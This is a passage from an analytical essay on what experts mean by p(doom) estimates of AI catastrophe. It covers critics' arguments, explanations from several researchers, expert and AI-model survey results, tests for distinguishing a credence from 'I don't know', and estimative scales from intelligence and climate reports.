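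One reader of the essay objected that uncertainty counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event and has no better reference class than the forecasts they reject. They do argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This is a respectable political principle, but it doesn't establish which policy is safer.

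### Their later work

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, in which AI transforms society over decades and people remain in control, but say they "have not tried to quantify probabilities". They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the capacity to cope with unforeseen harms. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction" and argue that much of the effort put into predictions is misdirected while nobody can settle them.

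Their view of the technology has changed more than their view of forecasting. In the guide they said the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. By November 2026 they were taking the prospect seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They plan to measure progress towards self-improvement to give society early warning of its effects. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers AI agents produced.

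Nothing in this later work supplies a reference class for extinction or a tested model of it, so the core of the 2024 argument stands. But Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that little evidence could change anyone's beliefs about AI risk in either direction, and that claim has held up poorly. Axios reported in September 2026 that within a year AI had made "breathtaking leaps" in autonomy, cyber capability and its ability to speed up AI research. This is evidence about how soon superintelligence might arrive, though it bears less directly on whether people could control it.

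### Borrowed authority

The critics who responded to Hubinger's post in the autumn of 2026 were more concerned with how the public hears such numbers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, compares p(doom) with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on more than a century of safety records. Both come as percentages, so a reader may assume that somebody calculated both. She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that the speaker's reputation takes the place of the missing data. (Like The Irish Times, Shendruk gives the deadline for Hubinger's ten percent as 2030.)

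Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* raises a similar worry. It mentions an investment strategist who told CNBC that it was 50/50 whether AI would destroy humanity by the middle of the century. The average viewer would take this as an estimate of how likely the event is, but it only measures the strategist's confidence.

The essay contrasts such figures with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could repeat the calculation and test it against the next year's records. The essay also distinguishes proximate estimates from ultimate ones. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists used hospitalisation rates, which were proximate estimates, to model the ultimate figure, the share of infected people who would die. They checked these models against actual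 deaths. AI researchers also have proximate estimates, such as how often an AI system behaves deceptively in a test, but they have no tested model for calculating the chance of extinction from them.

This seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer predictions about the next round of experiments. But the Cosmos essay goes too far in concluding that a p(doom) can't be wrong about the world, because by the accuracy argument it can be wrong even if no one can find out.

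The essay is more convincing when it asks people to choose how seriously they take their numbers. If p(doom) is a rough heuristic, they should stop multiplying it by billions of lives. If it is a serious input to policy, it has to meet the standards for such inputs. Gowers shows how easily the two uses mix. He doesn't know how worried he should be about extinction, but he reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1 percent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He can do this calculation without a p(doom), but he needs an estimate of how much the mathematicians' work would lower it, which is probably even harder to get.

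A number may also fail as a warning, because people interpret it so differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower. In their view, experts express vague fears as numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They disagree with the Center for AI Safety's public statement on extinction risk, but prefer its blunt wording to a percentage.

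### Ungrounded and insincere numbers

Shendruk calls p(doom) a hunch and soon after calls it "bullshit", which is a different accusation. A hunch can be an honest opinion, but the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

A number is ungrounded if no data or tested model supports it. It is insincere, as the word is used here, if the speaker doesn't mean it as a probability. The father of a missing climber may believe, with nothing to base it on, that there is a 90 percent chance his son is alive. His number is ungrounded but sincere, and he will keep the search going because of it. A doctor's number is insincere if she knows from good statistics that a patient has a 5 percent risk of a heart attack but says "20 percent" to frighten him into giving up smoking.

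A researcher may sincerely believe that the chance of catastrophe is fifty percent even if nobody can justify that number. The arguments about reference classes and track records address only whether the number is justified. To show that the researcher is only sounding an alarm, a critic needs evidence about the researcher, such as their giving journalists a higher figure than they give colleagues.

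*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) comes closer to the second accusation by asking what forecasts are for. People make them to help with decisions, but also as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising the forecasts that had come true. Harford also retells the story of an astrologer at the court of Louis XI of France who predicted that a lady would die within a week. She did, and the king planned to execute him but first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, which saved his life.

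We know the astrologer's answer wasn't a sincere forecast because of his situation, not because astrology is unreliable. AI researchers also have motives besides accuracy. Some want funding or influence, and some want a treaty. Insincerity is easier to get away with when a forecast lacks grounding, because data would eventually expose a meteorologist who exaggerated but can't yet expose someone who exaggerates p(doom). This is some reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence about any particular speaker.

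People's actions are better evidence. Gowers reports that Jacob Tsimerman announced, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Tsimerman was very worried that AI could kill everyone, though he also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, a philosopher's essay on responsible scepticism, rejects the idea that people who expect superintelligence soon are charlatans, partly because some of them have impressive forecasting records. Many people who give high numbers are therefore probably sincerely afraid, but this doesn't show whether they mean the number literally. A terrified person can say "fifty percent" the way others say "a million miles away", without lying or having estimated anything.

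### Critics who expect the worst

Yudkowsky believes that AI is very likely to kill everyone, but he still wishes people would stop trading p(doom)s. He wants estimates that depend on what people do, and *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his four other reasons. People with the same number may have very different ideas of how things will go. Forcing a vague intuition into a number may distort it. Most people have never had the basic training in calibration that would make their numbers meaningful. And people have come to treat the number like an astrological sign, as part of their identity, which makes it harder to think calmly about the facts. Only this last reason supports the view that the number isn't a forecast.

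He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Others in the discussion found this no clearer. They asked whose policy he meant, why a single policy should be both necessary and sufficient, and whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 10 percent, 1 percent or zero. One commenter thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. Another pointed out that numbers let people check whether their beliefs are consistent with each other, which is a good answer to the worry about distorted intuitions, at least for people who do the checking.

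Another writer who sees no realistic story in which superintelligence turns out well has called p(doom) a dumb meme. The writer complains that "doom" is ambiguous and that the number leaves out what a listener most needs to know, which is how the evidence has changed the speaker's mind. A pessimist might start with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will die out, then learn of a promising alignment technique that he considers eleven times as likely to turn up if humanity is going to survive. His odds would fall to 9 to 1, so he would give his p(doom) as 90 percent. A listener would hear only despair and not learn that he had just received very good news.

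The same writer finds the number fatalistic. If the head of a company announces that rivals probably won't slow down, the rivals may conclude that this company won't either, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. Other people give a low p(doom) because they assume humanity will be careful, and listeners may take the low number as a reason not to be. These are good reasons to state the conditions of a forecast, but they don't show that an unconditional forecast is meaningless, since a person can include everyone's likely behaviour, including their own, in the estimate.

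### What an imprecise number still tells listeners

Liron Shapira, who asks guests for their p(doom) on his podcast, Doom Debates, has answered both groups of critics. In his show notes for *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), he calls Narayanan and Kapoor's essay a simple misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology. This is unfair to the essay, which largely agrees with Alexander that people can give probabilities to unique events, but argues that estimates of AI catastrophe are too poorly justified to guide governments. The charge fits their book *AI Snake Oil* better. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes a passage where they call the whole idea of estimating the probability of such risks "not meaningful".

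Shapira has a stronger reply to the complaint about memes. He grants that if everyone put the risk somewhere between 10 and 90 percent, arguing over 30 or 70 would waste time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range, and either reject the question or give figures like 0.1 percent. He found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball much easier to follow once Tegmark had said more than 90 percent and Ball less than 0.1, because their disagreement about policy seemed to follow from those numbers. Shapira says the answer may carry only about one bit of information, as much as a yes-or-no answer, but he thinks this is the right question to ask first.

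This argument refutes the claim that listeners learn nothing from the number. Someone who says "fifty percent" has at least made clear that they don't consider the danger negligible. The argument doesn't show that the number is well grounded, and Shapira doesn't need it to. It also doesn't refute the reading of "fifty" as a warning, since a warning would convey the same information. On his account, listeners shouldn't read much into the difference between "fifty" and "thirty".

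### The number implied by a decision

People who refuse to give a number can still act on one. According to Scribner, the AI researcher Yann LeCun says any guess at p(doom) is a wild one, but he also says doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The comparison puts an upper limit on his p(doom), since it must be lower than the probability he gives to a nuclear holocaust.

Policies imply limits of this kind. Suppose a government judges that a safety rule would be certain to prevent any catastrophe and would cost a hundredth as much as one. If it rejects the rule after weighing costs against benefits, it is treating the chance of catastrophe as less than 1 percent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* describes Narayanan and Kapoor as wanting policymakers to stay noncommittal and not act on speculative estimates. But leaving AI unrestricted is also a choice, and how much sense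 it makes depends on the level of risk.

The Cosmos Institute essay answers that institutions often act without a headline probability. Governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the chance of the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, prefer cheap measures that they can reverse, and set levels of observable harm that would trigger stronger action. This is sensible, and it weakens the argument that we need a p(doom) to allocate resources. But someone still has to decide how much to spend on pandemics and how much on AI, and that decision involves an implicit judgment about how likely each danger is.

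Some decision rules are meant to work without probabilities. An article in Lawfare recommends "maximin" for AI, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. A rule like this needs some threshold, or governments would have to guard against every disaster anyone could imagine. The article's threshold is that regulation must reduce a "meaningful" catastrophic risk, and deciding what counts as meaningful requires at least a rough probability.

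The implicit number is usually only a limit, such as "less than 1 percent", and it depends on what the decision-maker thinks is at stake, so it can't justify anyone's fifty percent. But it does mean that critics who reject p(doom) and then recommend a policy should say how large a risk that policy can tolerate. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this when they ask for policies that suit a range of possible risks and would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader who raised the point about uncertainty wanted them to add that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

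## What AI experts say they mean, and what surveys of them show

Several people whose numbers are quoted as p(doom) have explained what they meant. Their explanations are better evidence of that than a bare percentage, but hardly any fits just one of the four readings.

### Irving's coin flip

Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute for almost a decade, wrote in TIME in October 2026 that he believes there is about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies because of AI smarter than humans. He compares the odds to a coin flip. He says people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, but this leaves open when the deaths would come.

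Irving says he is "not claiming precision" and uses the number to highlight that several of the most basic debates about AI's future and safety remain unresolved. Unresolved debates don't produce fifty percent by themselves, even if his explanation sounds like "I don't know". Irving says survival depends on AI's capabilities, its motivations and what people do. Suppose, as a simplification, that everyone dies only if all three turn out badly. If each were an independent coin flip, the chance of extinction would be one in eight. To get fifty percent, each would need about a 79 percent chance of turning out badly. If any one of them turning out badly were enough to kill everyone, three coin flips would give an 87.5 percent chance of extinction.

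Someone who arrives at fifty percent this way must therefore have some view about which side is stronger in the debates and how the debates fit together. Irving also argues for his estimate, starting with the capabilities an AI system would need to kill everyone. His number seems best read as a rough credence, probably with a wide range around it.

He also pairs the number with a demand for a pause in AI development, and he thinks recent warnings have understated the danger. We would expect both from someone using the number as a warning. But the demand doesn't help much in choosing between the readings, because most people who sincerely gave extinction a fifty percent chance would demand something too.

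Irving expects the debates to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. If he is right, little decisive evidence will arrive before then, and he may well say fifty percent again next year. An observer couldn't tell from that answer whether his credence was resilient, because nothing would have happened to move it.

### Christiano's several numbers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped pioneer ways to train AI from human feedback, published a set of estimates in April 2023 after seeing people misinterpret a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast. By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete.

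| Event | Christiano's estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

An interviewer who wanted a single p(doom) from Christiano could have reported 20 percent or "about fifty", depending on the event.

The estimates are consistent with each other, as credences should be. The 22 percent consists of 15 percent for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 percent for takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. Takeover accounts for 11 points of the 20 percent chance that most humans die. Someone who says "fifty" to mean "I don't know" wouldn't usually break an estimate into parts like this.

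In a discussion of the estimates, Christiano put the chance of takeover by systems that humans build at about 50 percent if nobody tried to prevent it, up from 15 percent. He added that he had very little idea how real a problem takeover was, and little sympathy for people who were confident either way. This conditional estimate is closer to an admission of ignorance than his 46 percent is.

Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". With one significant figure, a person can distinguish nine percentages, from 10 to 90. With half as much information, they could distinguish only three levels, roughly low, medium and high. He also said that he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, normally without learning anything new.

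Christiano's figure could go from 33 to 66 percent overnight, which is awkward for a Bayesian who thinks credences are exact. That change multiplies the odds by four, which ordinarily takes evidence four times as likely to turn up if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. He might still have a single credence and have measured it badly, but so large an error leaves little reason to believe in an exact value. A wide range fits his description better, since we would expect the single figure to vary while the range stayed the same. A reader suggested that he report the range, or the average of his answers on different days, instead of whatever he happened to think that day.

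He also advised readers not to defer to the 15 percent, the only figure closely related to his job, and to defer even less to the others. That advice would be unusual from someone who chose a number to alarm the public.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was "a high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. That timeframe is clearer than the one in his 2023 estimates, which counted from the arrival of powerful AI. But he gave no number, and "high" might mean 20 percent or 70 percent to someone thinking about the end of human control, so readers can't tell how far his credence has moved since he said 22 percent.

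### Hinton, Leike and a forum writer

Geoffrey Hinton has given different figures for what sounds like the same danger. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying in April 2024 that he thought the existential risk was "more than 50%". It also quotes him as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would give a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* reports that he described the chance of a good outcome as "Kinda 50-50".

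The usual explanation is that Hinton's higher figure reflects only his own arguments, while the lower one also gives weight to the views of colleagues who see less danger, so both could be sincere. The deadlines may also matter. At a constant yearly risk, a 10 percent chance of extinction in 20 years would take about 130 years to reach 50 percent. Hinton gives governments the lower figure, which is the opposite of what we would expect if he were exaggerating to frighten them.

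More recently Hinton has sounded less committed to any figure. In a 2026 BBC interview that Harford quotes, he called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". A person can believe that about everyone, including themselves, and still think one outcome more likely than the other. The remark fits badly with a precise credence of 10 percent but reasonably well with a range that includes 10 percent.

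Jan Leike, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, is the clearest case of a range, because the figure usually attributed to him is 10 to 90 percent. He doesn't appear to have chosen a midpoint, but other people may choose one for him. PauseAI's list, which runs from the most worried people to the least, places him just above Christiano and PauseAI's founder, whose own figure is 40 percent. That is about where someone who had said "fifty" would go. A reader who scans the list will assume Leike thinks catastrophe is about as likely as not, when he may have no view on whether it is more likely than not.

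A less famous example doesn't fit any of the readings as they stand. The forum post *Are we misreporting p(doom)s?* explains why its writer usually gives a p(doom) of 50 percent despite being unable to construct a convincing scenario in which continued AI development turns out well. The writer's mental simulations all end badly, but the writer then takes off 50 percentage points for things they don't know or haven't yet considered, by analogy with a weather forecast that shows rain in every run but is wrong half the time at ten days' range.

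This is a pessimist's fifty, and the arithmetic behind it is shaky. If the writer's picture of AI has a 50 percent chance of being right, then

p(doom) = 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × (chance of doom if the picture is wrong).

Taken literally, the explanation implies a total above 50 percent unless doom is impossible whenever the writer's picture is wrong. If doom would still be as likely as not in that case, the total is 75 percent. When a commenter suggested the term Knightian uncertainty, the writer agreed that this was exactly the idea. The writer therefore seems to mean something like "I expect the worst, but I don't trust my own expectations", and a listener who heard only "fifty percent" would not learn that the writer expects the worst.

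None of these people seems to have picked a number just to alarm others, though this is a small group and people rarely admit to exaggerating. They also had time to explain what they meant, while most researchers have answered the question only in surveys, where nobody asked them to explain.

### The survey of AI authors

The best-known survey of AI researchers is from 2023, which is old for this subject. It asked 2,778 of them several versions of a question about extinction. For the version with a deadline, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives as within 100 years, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent. A version without a deadline asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that its 1,321 answers also had a median of 5 percent,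 with a mean of 16.2 percent.

The mean, 14.4 percent, was nearly three times the median, so some answers must have been high. At least half of the respondents said 5 percent or less, which means the upper half averaged at least 23.8 percent. Some of the people who gave high answers surely meant them. Others may have written "50" because they had no idea. Respondents had to come up with their own numbers, and in experiments on health risks that format produced the most fifties.

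The effect on the mean could be large. If, for illustration, one respondent in ten wrote 50 to mean "I don't know", those answers would supply 5 of the mean's 14.4 points, and everyone else would average 10.4 percent. Leaving those answers out would barely change the median.

No one seems to have published a test of whether many AI researchers say "fifty" to decline the question. Such a test would start by comparing the number who answered exactly 50 with the numbers who answered 40 and 60. This should take little work, because AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, released new charts and open-source code for reanalysing it in December 2024. A spike at 50 wouldn't settle what those respondents meant, since rounding would also produce one. But if the counts fell smoothly from 40 to 50 to 60, it would be hard to argue that many researchers use "fifty" this way.

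There is some reason to expect a spike at fifty percent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. A researcher can publish good papers on image recognition for ten years without having to think about how an AI system might take over.

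### Newer panels

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, who had thought extensively about the subject and answered the organisers' questions in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. The answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent.

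The most common answers were in the twenties, with a second cluster at 50 and above. About fifteen people must have answered 50 percent or more, because the 75th percentile was exactly 50. Nine of them said 70 or more, which leaves about six between 50 and 69. People tend to give round numbers, so several of those six probably said 50. That could be chance, or it could reflect a group who think the odds are about even, but there are too few answers to tell which.

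Another problem, judging from the respondents' comments, is that two of the 59 could have given the same percentage for quite different events, or quite different percentages for the same event. One respondent put extinction itself below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even one without humans as they exist today. A third wondered how much control most people have over their time even now.

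The summit was for people who already worry about these risks, and some commenters complained that the organisers had mostly invited people with similar views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports much lower estimates from the institute's broader panel of AI experts, surveyed in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance by 2050, and 5 percent by 2100, of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

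The panel also answered under two assumptions about progress by 2030. Under slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant, while under rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), rise with later deadlines and with faster progress, as we would expect from people with some picture of how the danger arises. The 2022 tournament on existential risk found a similar pattern in its closing survey, according to Hadshar. When participants assumed that AI able to replace human workers would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts'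 median rose from 2 to 6 percent. People who answered "fifty-fifty" to everything wouldn't produce this pattern, but it is only modest evidence of knowledge, because anyone who sees two scenarios together can guess which one should get the higher number.

People who have argued about AI at length don't end up in the middle either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12 percent. So fifty percent is a minority answer among specialists, but it is not rare among those who work on existential risk.

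### When the question supplies the fifty

Some fifties in survey reports come from the people who wrote the questions. The summit's organisers asked attendees by what year they thought there would be a 50 percent chance of AGI, meaning AI able to do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033. A headline could fairly say that AI safety leaders see a "fifty percent chance of AGI by 2033", but the respondents chose only the year. A fifty that was set in the question can't be a blip, and it isn't evidence of how people use the phrase "fifty-fifty".

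The answer options matter too. Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. They adapted the question from the 2023 survey but offered seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", with "40–60% (roughly a coin flip)" in the middle. Among the 89 people they could match to a later survey, the median answer before the talk was in that middle range, and the mean was 50.5 percent.

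The audience had come to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin and Soares had told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so one would expect high numbers. But people could have produced the same average by picking one of the seven ranges at random. The expected mean of the midpoints would then have been exactly 50 percent, and the median would most likely have fallen in the middle range. The average alone doesn't rule this out, but the audience probably didn't answer at random, since 93 percent of them also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

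Small probabilities are even more sensitive to the format. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that the answer format can change the risk of extinction people state. A likely reason is that people asked for a percentage may stick to whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put extinction by AI before 2030 at 0.0001 percent, or one in a million. Rounding that up to 1 percent would multiply it by ten thousand. When people are asked for odds of "one in ...", a million is as easy to write as a hundred. The format should matter less to someone who believes the chance is fifty percent, because "one in two" and "50 percent" are equally easy to write.

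Dividing the danger into many parts can also raise the total. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. If business continued as usual, they gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent.

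The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance of a single event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a one in four chance of happening by 2031. That works out to roughly 16 percent by 2031, even though 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. The comparison is rough because the 18 risks surely overlap and the two groups were different people. But anyone who gives about 10 percent or more to every item on a long list will end up with a very high total, whatever they believe about AI as a whole.

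### Pandemic flu in 2005

Experts estimated the chance of another catastrophe in October 2005, when governments feared that the H5N1 strain of bird flu would start spreading easily between people. The epidemiologist Larry Brilliant was about to bring public health experts together with technology experts, who would advise on keeping society running. Brilliant, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and another colleague asked both groups for the probability that the virus would become able to spread efficiently between people within three years.

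*Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that most of the public health experts answered around 10 percent and a minority gave higher figures. The technology experts gave higher figures than the public health experts, and the article suggests this was because they had noticed how worried the health experts were and assumed the probability must be high. But a 10 percent chance was alarming enough, since the respondents expected the disease to kill 15 percent of the people who caught it.

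Another explanation is that the technology experts knew less about flu and so defaulted towards fifty percent, as Enke and Graeber's work on cognitive uncertainty would predict. If the first explanation also applies to AI, an engineer may hear frightened colleagues and infer a high p(doom) that those colleagues don't hold. If the second applies, the people who know least about the danger will give answers closer to fifty percent.

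The survey also shows that experts can be very worried about a catastrophe without answering "fifty-fifty". But the health experts had advantages that AI researchers lack. They knew of earlier flu pandemics, and they were asked about a precise event with a three-year deadline. The feared pandemic didn't happen, which was surprising for someone who had said 70 percent but not for someone who had said 10.

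### Forecasts by AI models

Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has also published forecasts made by AI models. For its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the institute puts the questions to four leading models every week. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale, and the institute takes the median of the four.

On 10 September, the AI models' median forecast for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47 percent by the end of 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The medians for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times those of the human experts. They are still far below Irving's 50 percent, even though the death of a tenth of humanity is a much broader event than extinction.

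The institute argues for taking the models seriously because one of them matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. It can't yet check either the models' or people's forecasts of catastrophes. The models also learned from human writing and can look up human forecasts, so their estimates are not independent of human ones.

AI models may be more useful for studying the survey questions. A researcher can put the same question to a fresh copy of a model hundreds of times, as an open question or with a list of ranges, and no copy will have access to another's answers. If the forecasts changed sharply with the format, that would be a reason to check human surveys for the same problem. It wouldn't show what Irving or Christiano meant, which we can learn only by asking them further questions.

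### Four questions for someone who says "fifty"

Psychologists and economists have already tried most of the questions worth asking. No single question is enough, because someone with a firm credence and someone with no idea will sometimes give the same answer.

| Question | A credence of 50% | "I don't know" | A wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is that a good estimate, or do you have no idea? | A good estimate | No idea | A rough estimate |
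| What are the lowest and highest figures you find reasonable? | Both close to 50 | Nearly 0 to 100, or no answer | Far apart, but excluding some figures |
| What is your figure now, some months later? | Changed only by news | Probably 50 again | Perhaps a different figure in the same range |
| What if we divide the outcomes differently? | The same total | A different total | The total may move within the range |

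The question about good estimates is the easiest to ask, and surveys should put it to everyone, not just to people who say 50. Kestin and Soares asked the Harvard audience a similar question about how confident they were, with "pure guess" as the lowest answer. Average confidence was 2.7 out of 5 before the talk. They report how confidence changed, but not whether people in the coin-flip range were more likely to call their answer a guess, which someone with their data could check in minutes.

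A survey could also assign people at random to an open question or a marked line, as in the Dutch experiment on health risks. In that experiment, 50 made up 13 percent of answers in one format and 9 percent in the other. With one answer per person, a survey would need about 950 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference like that at the usual 5 percent significance level. The 2023 survey of AI authors was large enough, but a summit with 59 respondents is far too small.

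When asking for a range, the interviewer should avoid giving examples, because people may copy the width of the ranges they hear. The interviewer could ask half the respondents for the range before the single number, because the two answers agreed more often in that order in the dementia study. Someone like Leike would find it easy to give a range. A person who means fifty percent literally should be able to say why 10 percent is too low.

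An expert who gives the same figure when asked again several months later may hold a firm credence, or may just say "fifty-fifty" out of habit. Well-known researchers will also remember what they told TIME and may repeat it. The interviewer should therefore ask in the first interview what would change the figure, and later ask whether any of those things has happened.

The Harvard survey shows what such a test can reveal, although it covered about an hour instead of several months. Before the talk, people who had heard a lot about the risk gave much the same estimates as people who had heard little. Afterwards, the 15 people with only a little prior familiarity had raised theirs by 12 percentage points on average. The 32 who had heard a great deal had raised theirs by 3, and among the ten self-described experts eight stayed put and two went down. Similar starting numbers had concealed very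 different amounts of resilience. (Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the poll was anonymous.)

Dividing the outcomes differently is the best way to measure how much a group relies on a default. Researchers would randomly give half the respondents a list of four kinds of catastrophe and one good future, and the other half a list of one catastrophe and four kinds of good future. Each list would cover every possibility, and each person would divide 100 percent among its five items. Someone who started from equal shares would begin with catastrophe at 80 percent on one list and 20 on the other. If people mix their own estimate with this default, giving the default a weight of w, their own estimates cancel out when we subtract one group's average from the other's:

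difference in total chance of catastrophe = w × (80 − 20) = 60w percentage points.

A group of researchers with settled credences would give nearly the same total on both lists. If the totals differed by 15 points, w would be 1/4, meaning that a quarter of the researchers' stated p(doom) came from the list. If they differed by 45 points, w would be 3/4.

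## How intelligence and climate reports separate likelihood from confidence

Readers of an intelligence report or a climate assessment can't ask follow-up questions, so they have to rely on the wording. The organisations that write these reports have therefore developed estimative language, standard phrases tied to ranges of probability. They have also had to decide how to distinguish "an even chance" from "we don't know".

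### The dispute over Yugoslavia

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This shocked the official, who had assumed much lower odds.

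Kent then asked the rest of the board the same question. The lowest odds anyone gave were 20 to 80, and the highest were 80 to 20. Although the members had worked over the text together and agreed on every word, they disagreed about whether an attack was more likely than not.

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, the 1964 essay in which he tells this story, Kent describes the table he and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up to stop it happening again. They first took eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but this made finer distinctions than their evidence could support. Their second attempt started with the numbers and had only five levels between certainty and impossibility.

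| Kent's phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

"Chances about even" therefore meant 40 to 60 percent, and analysts could use the phrase only if they had some evidence for odds in that range. If something was important but the evidence didn't justify any odds, they were to call it "possible", without an adjective like "serious" or "distinct". Kent thus had separate phrases for roughly even odds and for odds that analysts couldn't estimate, both of which people now express by saying "fifty percent".

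The word "possible" was meant to carry no odds, but it conveyed this badly. A CIA survey asked people what percentage each of 41 expressions stood for and found no satisfactory agreement on "possible". A reader who takes it to mean 20 percent won't realise that the writer declined to give an estimate.

Analysts were also under pressure to estimate things they couldn't. Kent says convention did not allow them to write "It is impossible to estimate such and such." If they tried, officials asked what they were paid for, or threatened to go to people who knew even less.

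### The phrases in use now

American analysts now follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) better known as ICD 203. The US Intelligence Community reports that the director reapproved it in June 2023. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). NATO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, each have their own scale.

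| Scale | Phrase for the middle | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Kent | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| US (ICD 203) | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| NATO | Even chance | 40–60% |
| IPCC | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| UK | None | "Realistic possibility" stops just below 50%, and "likely" starts at about 55% |

Climate scientists can describe a probability of either 35 or 65 percent as "about as likely as not". American intelligence analysts would have to call the first "unlikely" and the second "likely".

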